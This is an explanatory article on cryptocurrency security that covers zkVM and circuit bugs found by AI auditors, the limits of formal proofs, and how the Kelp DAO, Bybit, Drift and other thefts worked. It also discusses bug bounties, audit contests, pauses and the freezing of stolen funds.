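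Completeness bugs prevent valid programs from being proved. They don't lose anyone money, but if Ethereum comes to require a proof for every block, an attacker could stall the chain with a valid transaction that no prover can handle. zkSecurity looked for such bugs by running the same programs on several zkVMs and a reference simulator, and found seven completeness and execution bugs. Two of the zkVMs, for example, mishandled RISC-V's register x0, which is always zero because the processor discards anything written to it. A valid program can add 7 and 3 and write the result to x0, but the zkVMs' circuits required the discarded 10 to equal 0, so no proof was possible.

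### What AI found in production code

On May 29, 2026, Taylor Hornby found a flaw in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that handles private payments. The flaw was a missing equation in a circuit for multiplying points on an elliptic curve. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that someone could have created unlimited counterfeit coins undetectably. Because payments are private, nobody can prove cryptographically whether this happened. Four years of audits had missed the flaw before one of Anthropic's models revealed it during Hornby's review. Developers completed a fix on June 2, but according to BlockSec, Zcash's currency lost over 40% of its value after the disclosure.

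Axiom's AI auditor found a soundness bug in the system that produces Starknet's proofs and confirmed it by forging a proof of a wrong multiplication. Only an authorized prover could have exploited the bug, so users' money was not at risk. The code had passed an audit, and some of its circuits had proofs in Lean, but a rewrite in June 2026 removed a check the auditors had relied on. Sun first wrote that the auditors had missed the bug, but later corrected this.

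OpenVM also had a critical bug, despite its proofs. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* explains that the firm's auditor found it in a library for programs that run on OpenVM, not in the proving system. The bug let a dishonest prover forge a type of equation that many cryptographic checks depend on, including the one in Groth16.

These tools do better when someone tells them where to look. zkSecurity reports that its Circom auditor detected up to 66 of 70 known bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, but only up to 40 of 56 when given entire codebases. Chaliasos adds that the firm's AI auditors missed some bugs that people found later.

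### Proofs as targets

Chaliasos argues that proofs need adversarial review. A proof may establish the wrong theorem, or its model may leave out a value that the attacker controls. The deployed code may also differ from the verified code.

SP1 Hypercube had several of these problems. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct, announced that it and Nethermind had verified 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete, correct proofs for 51. The other 11 fell short in different ways:

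| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| One comparison | The theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1 |
| Six that read from memory | The proofs were unfinished, and four also used a specification for reading one byte instead of two or four |
| Three others | There was no theorem |
| One jump | The theorem assumed away some valid target addresses |

The theorem about the comparison was vacuous, like the contradictory rule in Certora's manual, so Lean accepted it. The comparison circuit turned out to be correct, so the mistake had hidden no bug. For the jump, however, a standard set of processor tests revealed that SP1 crashed on valid programs that used the excluded addresses. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

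After that discovery, Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable. This turned up the contradiction and the wrong specifications. Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system, recording exactly which version of the code they cover, and rebuilding the proofs whenever that code changes.

Circuit proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the Foundation warned Tornado Cash users about a system that today's computers can attack. A theorem about the circuit's equations would not protect those users from such an attack.

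The proof checker can also be a target. In July 2026, someone used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a bug in Lean's kernel, its core program. The false proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a reduced example. Checking a proof with two independent programs is still worthwhile, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each, but both programs have to be up to date.

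## Bridges, signing keys and the Kelp DAO, Drift and Bybit thefts

Some contracts release money when an outside party vouches for a fact or signs an order. A proof can show that such a contract waits for the required signatures, but not that the people and servers behind them are right. Thieves exploited this limitation in three cases where the contracts ran as written. They took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and $285 million from the trading protocol Drift and $292 million from a bridge run by Kelp DAO in April 2026.

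### The rule a bridge must keep

To get back tokens that a bridge has locked, a holder destroys the copies on the other chain, and the bridge releases the same number of originals. Let *L* be the number of locked tokens and *M* the number of copies. Let *F* be the number in transit, meaning that one chain has done its half of a transfer and the other has not. The bridge is sound if

$$L \ge M + F$$

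| Step | Locked on Ethereum | In transit | Copies on the second chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice locks 10 tokens | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The second chain issues 10 copies | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alice destroys 4 copies | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ethereum releases 4 tokens | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A forged message releases 5 more | 1 | 0 | 6 |

After the forgery, one token backs six copies. Whoever redeems first gets it, and the other holders get nothing.

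A token contract can enforce its own invariant because it stores all the balances, but no single contract can check the bridge rule, because *L* is on one chain and *M* is on another. A prover can therefore establish the rule only on two assumptions, that every message Ethereum accepts matches copies that were actually destroyed and that each message counts only once. The contract can enforce the second by numbering its messages, but it depends on whoever reports what happened on the other chain for the first.

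### Who vouches for the other chain

Bridges differ mainly in how they establish that a message is genuine:

| Design | When the contract accepts a message | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Committee with a multisig | A set number of members have signed it | That an attacker can't corrupt or deceive that many members |
| Verifiers chosen by each application | Every required verifier has signed it | The verifiers, and the application's choice of them |
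| Challenge window | Nobody has shown it to be false within a set time | That at least one honest observer is watching and can object |
| Light client | The contract itself has checked the other chain's block signatures and a Merkle proof that the event is in the block | The other chain's validators and the checking code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The contract has checked a short proof that the light client's checks succeed | The same, plus the circuit and the proof system |

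Light clients and zero-knowledge proofs remove the middlemen, but they need more complicated code. In 2022, an attacker created 2 million BNB by forging a Merkle proof that BNB Smart Chain's bridge accepted. Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, values these at about $570 million, of which the attacker got away with around $115 million. Code that checks Merkle proofs suits formal verification because its specification is short. The code must never accept a proof of a record that the tree doesn't contain.

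A bridge that uses validity proofs can still depend on a signing key. In June 2026, Ethereum accepted fake proofs of transfers from the Taiko chain and released about $1.7 million, according to Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026). *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) traces the attack to an off-chain prover's signing key.

Three thefts from bridges in 2022 cost more than $1 billion in total, and only one of them resulted from a plain coding error. Ronin, the bridge of the game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of its nine validators. The thieves obtained four keys from the game's developer, Sky Mavis, and got the fifth signature through an old permission that nobody had revoked. The bridge was therefore much less secure than it would have been with nine independent validators, because one company's systems could produce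 enough signatures. Formally verifying Ronin's contract would not have revealed this weakness.

Wormhole's code on Solana was supposed to check that the bridge's guardians had signed each message. It read a record of verified signatures but did not check that the record was genuine. An attacker supplied a fake record and created 120,000 wrapped ether without making a deposit. A prover could have caught this bug by checking the rule that nobody can create tokens without valid guardian signatures, if its model let the caller choose the record.

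The Nomad bridge treated a message as valid if the Merkle root stored for it was on a list of accepted roots. The stored root defaulted to zero for unproved messages, and an upgrade had put zero on the list, so every unproved message passed. Hundreds of people copied the first thief's transaction with their own addresses and helped take about $190 million. The fault was in a deployed value, as with the setup step that Veil and Foom skipped, and a proof that assumed the list was correct would have missed it.

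Coding errors in bridges remain common. Hacken counted seven exploits of this kind in the second quarter of 2026, with losses of $32.8 million. In most of them, the code failed to check that a transfer's claimed value matched its real value.

### Kelp DAO: a genuine signature on a false message

Kelp DAO accepts deposits of ether and issues a token called rsETH in return. Copies of rsETH circulated on other chains, including Unichain and Arbitrum, and a contract on Ethereum called the adapter held the originals that backed them. The bridge used LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose its own verifiers. A verifier watches the source chain and signs the messages it accepts as genuine. For messages from Unichain to Ethereum, Kelp required a single verifier, which the company LayerZero Labs operated.

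Verifiers learn what has happened on a chain by querying servers that run the chain's software, known as RPC nodes. LayerZero Labs queried two nodes of its own as well as outside providers. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) reconstructs the attack:

1. On March 6, the attacker tricked one of the company's developers into downloading a malicious code repository. It installed malware that stole session keys, the credentials that keep a user logged in.
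2. From March 30, the attacker used these keys to explore the company's cloud systems.
3. Between April 16 and 18, the attacker altered the software running on the two internal nodes. The nodes then gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to the company's monitoring tools.
4. At 16:30 UTC on April 18, the attacker flooded the outside providers with traffic. The verifier could no longer reach them and fell back on the two altered nodes.
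5. The nodes reported a transfer of 116,500 rsETH from Unichain that had never taken place. The verifier signed the message, and at 17:35 the adapter released the tokens to the attacker.

Investigators found no sign that the attacker had stolen the verifier's signing keys. The contract checked whether the registered signers had signed the message, and they had.

Anyone who compared the two chains could easily see the forgery. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) notes that Unichain's counter of outgoing messages stood at 307 when Ethereum accepted message 308. The adapter's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. The verifier also signed message 309, for another 40,000 rsETH, but Kelp had already frozen the recipient's address and the release failed.

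The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike attributed the theft to North Korea with high confidence. They linked it with medium confidence to TraderTraitor, the group that carried out the Bybit theft.

### How the loss reached Aave

The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH, worth $221 million, with the lending protocol Aave. They borrowed 82,650 wrapped ether and 821 wstETH against this collateral, together worth about $193 million. Aave's contracts valued the rsETH at the oracle's price and lent accordingly.

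Two days later, the copies on other chains totaled 152,577 rsETH, while the adapter held only 40,373. Much of that balance probably came from the attacker, who deposited about 36,200 rsETH on Arbitrum. Moving those tokens there through Kelp's bridge would have locked the same number in the adapter.

The shortfall was 112,204 rsETH, and Kelp had to decide who would bear it. If all holders shared it, each token would lose

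$$\frac{112{,}204}{629{,}689 + 112{,}204} \approx 15.1\%$$

of its value. The attacker's largest loan was $121.3 million against collateral of $131.1 million. After a 15.1% cut, the collateral would be worth $111.3 million, which would leave Aave's lenders $10 million short. Over all borrowers, Aave estimated a bad debt of $123.7 million. By the same arithmetic, the attacker's own loans made up only about $15 million of this. The rest would have come from other people who had borrowed close to the limit against rsETH.

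If the loss fell only on the copies, each would be worth 40,373/152,577, or 26.5%, of its former value. In that case, the estimated bad debt was $230.1 million, all of it outside the main Ethereum market. Aave later lowered the two estimates to $62.4 million and $162.5 million, after Arbitrum's governance seized some of the stolen funds. Hacken estimates that the theft left about $177 million in bad debt and reports that a separate backstop later covered it.

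Even depositors who had never owned rsETH could not withdraw their wrapped ether from Aave on five chains, because borrowers had taken nearly all of it, leaving less than $20 unborrowed on each chain.

A proof of Aave's lending code would have remained valid throughout. In the model of Morpho described earlier, lenders stay covered as long as the collateral's price does not fall too far in one step. With loans of up to 95% of the collateral's value, the limit is a 5% fall. If a token loses 15% or 74% of its backing, the theorem is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that lenders are covered.

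### The dispute over the single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp for using one verifier despite advice to use several. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026) reports Kelp's reply that one verifier was the default for new tokens and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate. LayerZero then said that Kelp had started with several verifiers and reduced the number itself. According to Unchained, the researcher Banteg could not establish which configuration Kelp had originally deployed, but observed that LayerZero was now criticizing its own default setup.

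Kelp's single-verifier setup was common. Unchained cites data showing that about 47% of some 2,665 active LayerZero applications had used a single verifier in the previous 90 days. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that LayerZero conceded in May that it should not have let its own verifier be the only one checking high-value transfers.

LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign for any application that requires no other verifier. It has also announced a default of at least three required verifiers. The contracts still enforce whatever each application configures, so a project can rely on a single verifier run by another company.

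### What a model of the whole system would need

Auditors had reviewed Kelp's contracts, but the weakness was in a setting and in another company's servers. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole system would have exposed the weakness before launch. Such a model lists every party the system trusts and every property it should guarantee, then works out which properties fail if a given party is compromised. With the verifier included as a party, the model would have shown that a single dishonest signature could empty the adapter, and that the thief could immediately borrow against the tokens on Aave because no deposit limit prevented this. Kelp could then have weighed adding a second verifier or a withdrawal limit against the money at risk.

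Runtime Verification's argument is sound but incomplete, and the company sells this kind of work. Its post, published two days after the theft, described a compromised signer, but the attacker had corrupted the signer's data. With one verifier, both attacks have the same result. The results differ once Kelp adds a second verifier, so the model has to include the nodes that supply the data.

Suppose the verifier queries two internal nodes, *a* and *b*, and one outside provider, *e*. It signs a false message if

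$$\text{key stolen} \;\vee\; \big(a \text{ lies} \wedge b \text{ lies} \wedge (e \text{ lies} \vee e \text{ is offline})\big)$$

If the modeler had left out the last condition, that *e* is offline, the model would have excluded the real attack, implying that an attacker must either steal the key or corrupt all three sources. LayerZero Labs has since changed its rule so that the verifier needs agreement from several independent sources. An outage can still stop the verifier from signing, but it no longer makes a forgery easier.

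With a second verifier, a forgery is possible only if this condition is true for both. If the two verifiers have separate keys but query the same nodes, one attack on those nodes deceives both. A model that includes the verifiers but not the nodes would leave out this shared dependency and make the system look safer than it is.

The model also has to cover configuration changes. According to LayerZero Labs, the account that set Kelp's configuration was externally owned, so anyone holding its single private key could lower the number of verifiers. A proof that forgery requires two dishonest verifiers would be worth little if the model treated the number of verifiers as fixed.

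People could see without a formal model that relying on one verifier creates a single point of failure. OpenZeppelin points out that LayerZero's own documentation recommended at least two, and a script could have checked Kelp's settings against that recommendation. A formal model is more useful for finding less obvious combinations, such as an outage at one provider together with malware at another, but only if the people building it think to include outages.

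### Bybit: signers who saw a different transaction

Exchanges and protocols often keep large sums in a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign. Bybit used one from Safe, which provides both the contract and a website, Safe{Wallet}, where owners prepare and approve transactions. The central property of the contract is easy to state:

$$\text{the contract executes } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{enough owners have signed } t$$

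This property held during the Bybit theft in February 2025. AMBCrypto reports that the security firm Sygnia found that hackers had broken into the cloud storage behind Safe's website and added code aimed at Bybit. The code changed the details of a transaction while the wallet's owners were signing it. The owners believed they were approving a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but they signed an order that replaced the wallet's code with the hackers' code, which let the hackers withdraw everything in the wallet.

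To protect the owners, a second property would have to hold as well:

$$\text{an owner has signed } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{that owner saw an accurate description of } t$$

No proof about the contract can establish this, because the contract receives only a signature and has no access to the web page the owner was reading. Adding signers would not have helped much either, since they would all have used the same page.

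A separate device that decodes the transaction and displays what it does would give the owners a second source of information. According to AMBCrypto, part of the problem is poor compatibility between wallet software and secure devices such as those made by Ledger. Developers can try to prove that a device decodes every transaction correctly, which is a much smaller task than verifying a website and the computers it runs on. But the owners still have to read and understand the display.

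A mandatory waiting period for changes to the wallet's code could also have limited the damage. The same signatures would have posted a public request on the blockchain, and Bybit could have moved its money before the change took effect. A prover can check that a wallet's code enforces this kind of rule.

In 2026, attackers again targeted users through a website's code. Gattermayer and colleagues list a theft from users of the betting market Polymarket through a third-party script on its site.

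### Drift: approvals that never expired

Drift offers lending and margin trading on Solana. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could change them with immediate effect. On April 1, 2026, an attacker used two members' signatures to take over the protocol.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly unless someone submits it, because it has to refer to a recent block. A durable nonce replaces that reference with a number stored in a special account, and the transaction stays valid until someone changes the number. This is useful for people who sign on an offline computer, but it also lets someone who tricks a signer keep the signature and choose when to use it.

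BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the preparations from the blockchain and Drift's own timeline. On March 11, the attacker withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash, which financed a new token called CVT. They minted 750 million of the tokens and traded them with themselves to create a price history near $1. By March 23, two council members had signed transactions that used durable nonces. Four days later, Drift changed the council's membership, which made these signatures useless. By March 30, the attacker had again obtained enough signatures, this time from the new council.

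On April 1, Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, the attacker submitted two stored transactions within seconds of each other. The first created a proposal to hand over control of the protocol and approved it once. The second added the other approval and carried out the proposal. As administrator, the attacker then:

1. made CVT acceptable as collateral on generous terms;
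2. switched its price feed to an oracle they controlled and raised the price;
3. loosened the limits on withdrawals;
4. deposited CVT and withdrew about $285 million of other people's assets in 31 transactions over 12 minutes.

How the attacker deceived the signers is less certain. According to wublock's *Drift Loses $285 Million*, Drift suspected targeted social engineering or disguised transaction data. BlockSec found no stolen keys. Hacken describes the attacker as being in contact with Drift's team for about six months, much longer than the three weeks of preparations visible on the blockchain.

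Every step after the takeover used powers that Drift's code gave its administrator. A proof that only the administrator can change an oracle would have been correct. A solvency proof would have had to assume that the oracle reports market prices, and the attacker made that assumption false with an authorized command. The bZx attacker had to spend thousands of ether to distort a price, whereas Drift's new administrator could choose the price directly.

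### Bitget and Binance

Attackers can take an exchange's money without stealing its keys or exploiting a smart contract. On September 24, 2026, the exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million from wallets it used for withdrawals. Mascellino (2026), in *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*, reports the company's explanation that a flaw in another firm's security product gave the attacker high-level internal credentials. The attacker used them to send withdrawal commands that bypassed Bitget's risk controls. The company has so far ruled out stolen private keys. Stablecoin issuers froze $318,000 of the stolen funds, according to White, in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*, but the attacker had converted most of the rest into currencies that no company can freeze.

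Five weeks later, Binance, the largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion, more than four times Bybit's loss. Matthews reports that the company suspected hackers had compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to approve withdrawals. TRM Labs, which analyzes blockchain data, attributed the theft to TraderTraitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

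A verified smart contract could have helped at either exchange only if it restricted what authorized commands could do.

### Limits that a contract can enforce

If a contract requires *m* of *n* signers, an attacker needs to control or deceive *m* of them to forge an approval. If *n* − *m* + 1 signers refuse to sign or lose their keys, the remaining signers can't approve anything.

| Arrangement | Signers needed to forge an approval | Signers needed to block all approvals |
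|---|---|---|
| Kelp's verifier, 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two required verifiers, 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Drift's council, 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ronin's validators, 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |

Drift's threshold protected well against lost keys but poorly against fraud. Some projects require even fewer signatures. The stablecoin issuer StablR let any one of three keys create new coins, and Hacken records that StablR lost $2.8 million after someone compromised one of them.

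A prover can show that a contract counts *m* different signers and rejects duplicates, but not that the signers are independent. If each signer has a 5% chance of being deceived, independently of the others, the chance that two particular signers are both deceived is 0.25%. If they rely on the same website, as Bybit's signers did, that chance may be close to 5%.

**Delays.** A timelock makes a contract wait before it carries out an approved change. The property to prove is

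$$t_{\text{execution}} \ge t_{\text{publication}} + \Delta$$

where Δ is the waiting period. The clock has to start when the proposal appears on the blockchain, not when the members sign. Drift's attacker held signatures for at least two days before using them, so a one-day delay counted from signing would already have passed. Counted from publication, it would have given Drift a day to notice that someone was about to take control. BlockSec considers such delays critical for administrative powers. It also recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke.

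A delay only helps if someone is watching and can stop the change or get the money out. It also slows urgent repairs, so many protocols let a small group pause the protocol immediately.

**Limits on amounts.** Suppose a contract never releases more than *A* in any period of length *T*, and the defenders need time *r* to stop an attack. The loss is then at most

$$A\left\lceil \frac{r}{T} \right\rceil$$

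Aave began freezing its rsETH markets about 85 minutes after the theft from Kelp. If a bridge limited withdrawals to $10 million per hour and the reaction time were the same, a thief could take at most $20 million. This holds whether the thief has stolen a key, deceived a signer or corrupted a verifier's data, so the specification doesn't have to cover each method. But an honest user with $50 million in the bridge would have to wait several hours to withdraw it all.

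A withdrawal limit must also constrain whoever can change it. Drift had withdrawal limits, but the administrator could loosen them immediately. A useful specification would therefore require that any increase take effect only after a delay, and that no other function can bypass that delay.

LayerZero's verifier contract splits authority between two kinds of accounts. Signers approve messages, while administrators only deliver the signed messages to the blockchain. According to LayerZero Labs, an attacker with an administrator's key could delay messages or take the fees, but could not forge an approval or change the list of signers. A prover could check this claim for every function an administrator can call, in every possible state. Drift, by contrast, gave a single administrator power over collateral, prices and withdrawal limits, all of which the thief needed.

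Bridge developers can combine these limits with a proof that every release uses up one approved message and pays exactly the stated amount to the stated recipient. That proof would rule out errors like those at Wormhole and Nomad if it also covers the deployed settings and any data the caller can supply. It would not have stopped the forged message at Kelp, which had the approval that the contract required.

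None of these properties prevents a person from signing the wrong transaction. When Drift changed its council on March 27, the contract correctly rejected the signatures the attacker had collected from the old council, but the attacker had new ones within three days.

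## Audits, bug bounties, pauses and upgrades

Few projects rely on proofs alone. Chaliasos describes the usual defenses as tests and fuzzing, one or more audits before a major release, perhaps a bug bounty, and some monitoring. Many projects also let someone pause a contract or replace its code once an attack has started. These powers can protect funds after every reviewer has missed a bug, but whoever holds them can also misuse them. If the code is replaced, a proof about the old code doesn't cover the new code.

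### Paying people to find bugs

An audit firm charges for its staff's time, so the client pays the same whether the audit finds ten bugs or none. Missing a bug hurts the firm's reputation but usually doesn't reduce its fee. Sherlock is an exception because it also insures protocols, and it agreed to pay $4.5 million after missing the bug in Euler. Deadlines also force auditors to choose between hunting for critical bugs and catching every small one. Zellic, an audit firm, says it would rather not make that choice.

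In an audit contest, a project opens its code to independent researchers for a fixed period and they compete for a prize pool. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* describes the format as a cross between an audit and a bounty. Code4rena introduced it in 2021, and Sherlock and Cantina run contests too. Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* gives Code4rena's standard payout rules. If a project puts up $100,000, $96,000 is for bugs of high or medium severity, and the project gets this money back if nobody finds one. The other $4,000 is split among the three best reports on minor issues. The project also pays a judge, who may have to sort through thousands of submissions.

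The refund is good for the project but moves the risk to the researchers. If the code is sound, nearly all of them work for nothing, so the best have a reason to pick code that looks buggy. The prizes can be large, though. In 2024 the developers of zkSync, a blockchain that settles on Ethereum, put $1.1 million of a $5 million security budget into one contest. One researcher won more than $500,000 of it, which Runtime Verification (2024) called a record for such contests. Over five years, Code4rena ran at least 512 audits that produced 26,898 findings, according to API Evangelist's *Code4rena*. Of those findings, 1,607 were of high severity, or about three per audit.

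A bounty program pays for valid reports for as long as it stays open. Immunefi, the best-known platform, had passed $100 million in payouts for just over 3,000 reports by June 2024 (The Block, *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts*, 2024). The average was about $33,000 per report, but single rewards can be much higher, such as the $450,000 Aztec Labs paid in 2023.

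This system works poorly for shared libraries. When OpenZeppelin opened a bounty program for its widely used contract library, the top reward was $25,000. A bug in such a library can expose the money of every protocol that uses it, but the library's developers hold none of that money, so they can't offer a share of it as a reward. The bug behind the Cetus hack was also in a library.

### Reporting a bug or exploiting it

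Suppose someone finds a bug that exposes *V* dollars. The project offers a bounty of *B* and has a probability *r* of accepting the report and paying. A thief would manage to keep a share *s* of the money. Let *P* be the dollar value the finder puts on everything that speaks against stealing, including prison and a bad conscience. Reporting is then the better choice if

$$rB > sV - P$$

The Cetus hack supplies some real numbers. The attacker took $223 million, but according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, only about $61 million left the Sui blockchain before validators froze the rest. Cetus then offered the attacker $6 million to return 20,920 ether and promised not to contact the police, as ForkLog reports. Suppose Cetus had offered the same $6 million beforehand, as a bounty it was certain to pay:

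| | Kept by the thief | Value of *P* above which reporting is better |
|---|---|---|
| Without the freeze | $223 million | $217 million |
| With the freeze | $61 million | $55 million |

Even a bounty of 10% of the money at risk, about $22 million, would have paid less than the theft. Bounties therefore mainly give people who would not steal anyway a reason to spend time looking for bugs. The freeze reduced the financial advantage of stealing over reporting far more than any plausible bounty could have.

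Offering to let a thief keep part of the stolen funds if they return the rest makes stealing first and negotiating later look more attractive. A thief who accepts $6 million on these terms earns about 180 times the average Immunefi bounty.

### AI-generated reports and AI reviewers

In 2026 AI has probably lowered *r*, the chance that an honest report gets paid. Chaliasos writes that bounty programs are filling up with valuable findings, duplicates and worthless AI-generated reports. Submitting a false report takes almost no effort, but a person has to read it before rejecting it. He says it is becoming normal to close programs because of this noise, though he doesn't say how many have closed. He considers closing them a mistake because it also shuts out reports of real bugs. He would rather programs used AI to sort reports and made worthless ones harder to submit.

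Code4rena announced its closure in May 2026, and Immunefi took over its bounty customers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*. The closure may have a simpler explanation than AI. Zellic had bought Code4rena in 2024, according to TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, and had stopped charging platform fees for contests. Tong described contest platforms as simple software that anyone could build, and wrote that Zellic made its money from private audits.

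Chaliasos advises projects to run an AI reviewer continuously and, after every new bug, to teach it to look for that type of bug in later versions. He also writes that a three-year-old audit is usually "almost worthless", even if the code hasn't changed. His firm sells audits and an AI reviewer, so it could benefit if projects follow this advice.

Balancer's history partly supports the claim that an old audit is "almost worthless". Trail of Bits says that the industry did not see rounding errors as a major risk in 2021, but that thefts exploiting them became more common in 2023 and 2024. The firm rated the arithmetic of Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" in 2021 and would now rate code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak". An auditor reviewing the same code in 2024 would have known better what to look for. But the claim goes too far, since the bugs that an old audit removed are still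 gone. If the code doesn't change, a proven theorem about it stays true, and only the list of properties can become outdated.

The evidence for AI reviewers is mixed. In the tests described earlier, AI tools missed some real bugs and reported others that did not exist. Chaliasos complains that vendors can easily show that a tool produces findings, but not that the findings are valid and worth a developer's time. A simple scan costs about a dollar per contract, so an AI review before deployment is still clearly worth the money, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the contract is safe.

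### Pauses, limits, delays and proxies in code

Once a contract is live, developers can use only the emergency controls they built into it. This simplified vault has a pause, a withdrawal limit and a time delay. Each `require` line stops the transaction if its condition is false.

```
withdraw(amount):
    require not paused
    if now >= hourStart + 1 hour:
        hourStart = now
        spent = 0
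    require spent + amount <= limit
    require balance[caller] >= amount
    spent = spent + amount
    balance[caller] = balance[caller] - amount
    pay caller amount

pause():
    require caller == guardian and now < pauseDeadline
    paused = true

proposeLimit(newLimit):
    require caller == admin
    pending = newLimit
    readyAt = now + 2 days

applyLimit():
    require readyAt > 0 and now >= readyAt
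    limit = pending
    readyAt = 0
```

The pause works only in functions that check it. If the developer leaves that check out of `withdraw`, the function will keep paying out after the guardian triggers the pause. Euler's health check similarly failed to protect the one function that didn't call it.

A subtler problem with the withdrawal limit is that it resets on the hour. If the limit is $10 million, a thief can take $10 million at 12:59 and another $10 million at 13:00. If the specification allows no more than $10 million to leave in any 60 minutes, a prover will return these two withdrawals as a counterexample. Cutting the limit to $5 million fixes this, because any 60-minute period overlaps at most two of the contract's hours.

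The delay gives users two days to see a proposed limit and withdraw if they dislike it. Delay contracts can also have bugs. OpenZeppelin started its bounty program after Immunefi told it about a critical vulnerability in `TimelockController`, its ready-made contract for such delays.

A proxy makes the code itself replaceable:

```
on any other call:
    run the code at implementation on this contract's storage

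upgradeTo(newAddress):
    require caller == admin
    implementation = newAddress
```

Users send their money to the proxy, which keeps all the records but runs code from a second contract. To upgrade, the administrator points the proxy to a new contract by changing one stored address. The new code can do anything with the existing records and money, and can bypass the pause, the limit and the delay. Bybit's signers unknowingly approved a change of this kind. The new code must also keep every existing variable in its old storage slot, or it will read one variable's value as another's.

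### How quickly defenders react

Zhou and colleagues measured how long victims took to pause. Of the 183 victims they examined, 87 had a pause function:

| Time from the start of the incident to the pause | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 |
| No pause within 48 hours | 36 |

Responses appear much faster in a newer study, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), which examined 52 emergency interventions. The median response took about 30 minutes when a few key holders could act on their own and 60 to 90 minutes when an appointed council had to act. Votes took days to weeks. But Elem and Talmon measured from when someone detected the attack, while Zhou and colleagues measured from when it began. Elem and Talmon also selected well-documented cases in which somebody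 intervened, so victims that never reacted are missing. The two studies therefore can't show how much faster defenders have become.

Acting quickly did not guarantee success in the newer sample. Containment scores averaged 38.0% for key holders, 54.4% for councils and 87.8% for votes. However, there were only five votes, and they mostly recovered money that someone had already frozen or that the thief could not yet move.

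No person can react in time to a theft that fits into one transaction, but a pause can prevent the next theft. Kelp lost 116,500 rsETH in a single release. Its emergency multisig paused the main contracts 46 minutes later, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The attacker's next two attempts, each for 40,000 rsETH, failed. Live Bitcoin News puts them at 18:26 and 18:28 UTC, five and seven minutes after the pause.

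The Balancer hack shows what happens when pools can no longer be paused. Balancer could pause each pool only until a set deadline, after which nobody could interfere with it. When the attack came, the deadline had passed for the older composable pools, known as v5, but not for the newer v6 pools. Rekt reports that a monitoring service raised the alarm at 07:46 UTC and that Balancer had paused its v6 pools about 21 minutes later. The first copycat appeared at 08:39, when the v5 pools were still open. "Any pools that could be paused have been paused," the company said in a statement quoted by Payment Expert (2025). The attack mainly affected v5 pools, according to SecurityWeek.

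Elem and Talmon conclude that a pause power should expire only after the code has reached a milestone, such as formal verification or a long bounty period without critical findings. This rule might not have helped Balancer. Certora had proved the pools solvent in 2022, and the bounty program had run for years, so the developers could have declared both milestones reached and let the power lapse.

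### Freezing stolen funds on Sui and Arbitrum

A blockchain can sometimes stop a thief when the protocol running on it can't. After the Cetus hack, Sui's validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. This froze $162 million, but returning the money to its owners required a transfer that the attacker would never sign.

The Sui Foundation therefore asked validators to vote on a change to the blockchain's rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the SUI that it and its supporters had committed to the network. Validators with more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. Less than 1% voted no, and the vote ended after two days, according to The Defiant. The new rule let a chosen address act as each of the attacker's two addresses,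 but only for one specified transaction each. The money went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec each held two keys.

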